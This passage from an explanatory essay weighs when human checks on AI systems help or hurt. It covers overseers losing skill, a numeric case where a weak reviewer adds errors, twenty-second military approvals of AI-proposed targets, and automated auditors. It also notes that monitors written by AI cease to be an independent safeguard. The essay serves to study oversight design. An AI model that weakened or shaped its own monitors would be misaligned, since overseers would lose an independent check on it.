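If builders instead responded to the 5-point loss of skill by cutting practice by 12 points, each round would be larger than the last, and checking would eventually disappear. If they responded by adding 4 points of practice, the fall would shrink to about 7 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on the builders' response. Nobody has measured the size of that response or established whether it usually adds or reduces practice.

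### When a weak human check does more harm than good

Some human checks are so weak that removing them would make a system safer. Suppose an AI is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases. Its overseer catches 30 of the 100 errors but also overrules 198 (2%) of the right answers, leaving 268 errors instead of 100. Keeping the overseer is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 6.6 times as much harm as a wrongly overruled answer. In the trial of doctors with written cases, GPT-4 alone likewise did better than the doctors who could consult it.

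A weak check can also give false assurance. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes military officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve targets proposed by AI. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and didn't examine how the system had chosen the targets. This approval lets commanders point to a human decision that hardly took place, so they have less reason to demand a better safeguard. Removing it wouldn't make the targeting safer by itself.

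Automated checks could also review more than people can. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI auditors could examine every decision a government agency's AI makes, where human auditors can only take samples. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, likewise expect that automated tools could do some oversight better or more cheaply than people. They compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. Most software is probably better because programmers use these languages, even though few of them can read the machine code that a compiler translates their programs into.

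Programmers came to trust compilers this much over decades of use, on a task with a fairly precise definition of correctness. An organisation that wants to remove a human check from an AI system needs to know how often the system is wrong, and to learn this from a source that doesn't share the system's mistakes. Waymo has crash records, and in its published analyses its driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. But these analyses compare the cars with ordinary drivers, not with drivers supervising an automated car, so they don't directly measure the benefit of removing the supervisor. In many office jobs, the main record of errors comes from human reviewers and stops when they leave. The external review of DeepMind's safety case adds that if AI systems help to write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI, those monitors are no longer an independent safeguard.

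Builders can also automate most of the work and still give people practice. In the experiment on meals that Trattner describes, people learned from an AI's explanations when it left the decision to them. On some changes, a code-review tool could likewise show the engineer the relevant code and past orders but withhold its verdict until she had given hers. The shop could also send her one change in ten with the tool switched off, and have the tool check those changes afterwards. She would keep some practice, and the shop would find out what she misses without releasing her mistakes.

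Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work could leave researchers more time for oversight, but that companies might use this time to make AI more capable instead. The shop has the same choice. If the agent saves the shop's engineer four hours a day, she can spend half an hour on unaided review, unless her manager fills all four hours with more pull requests.
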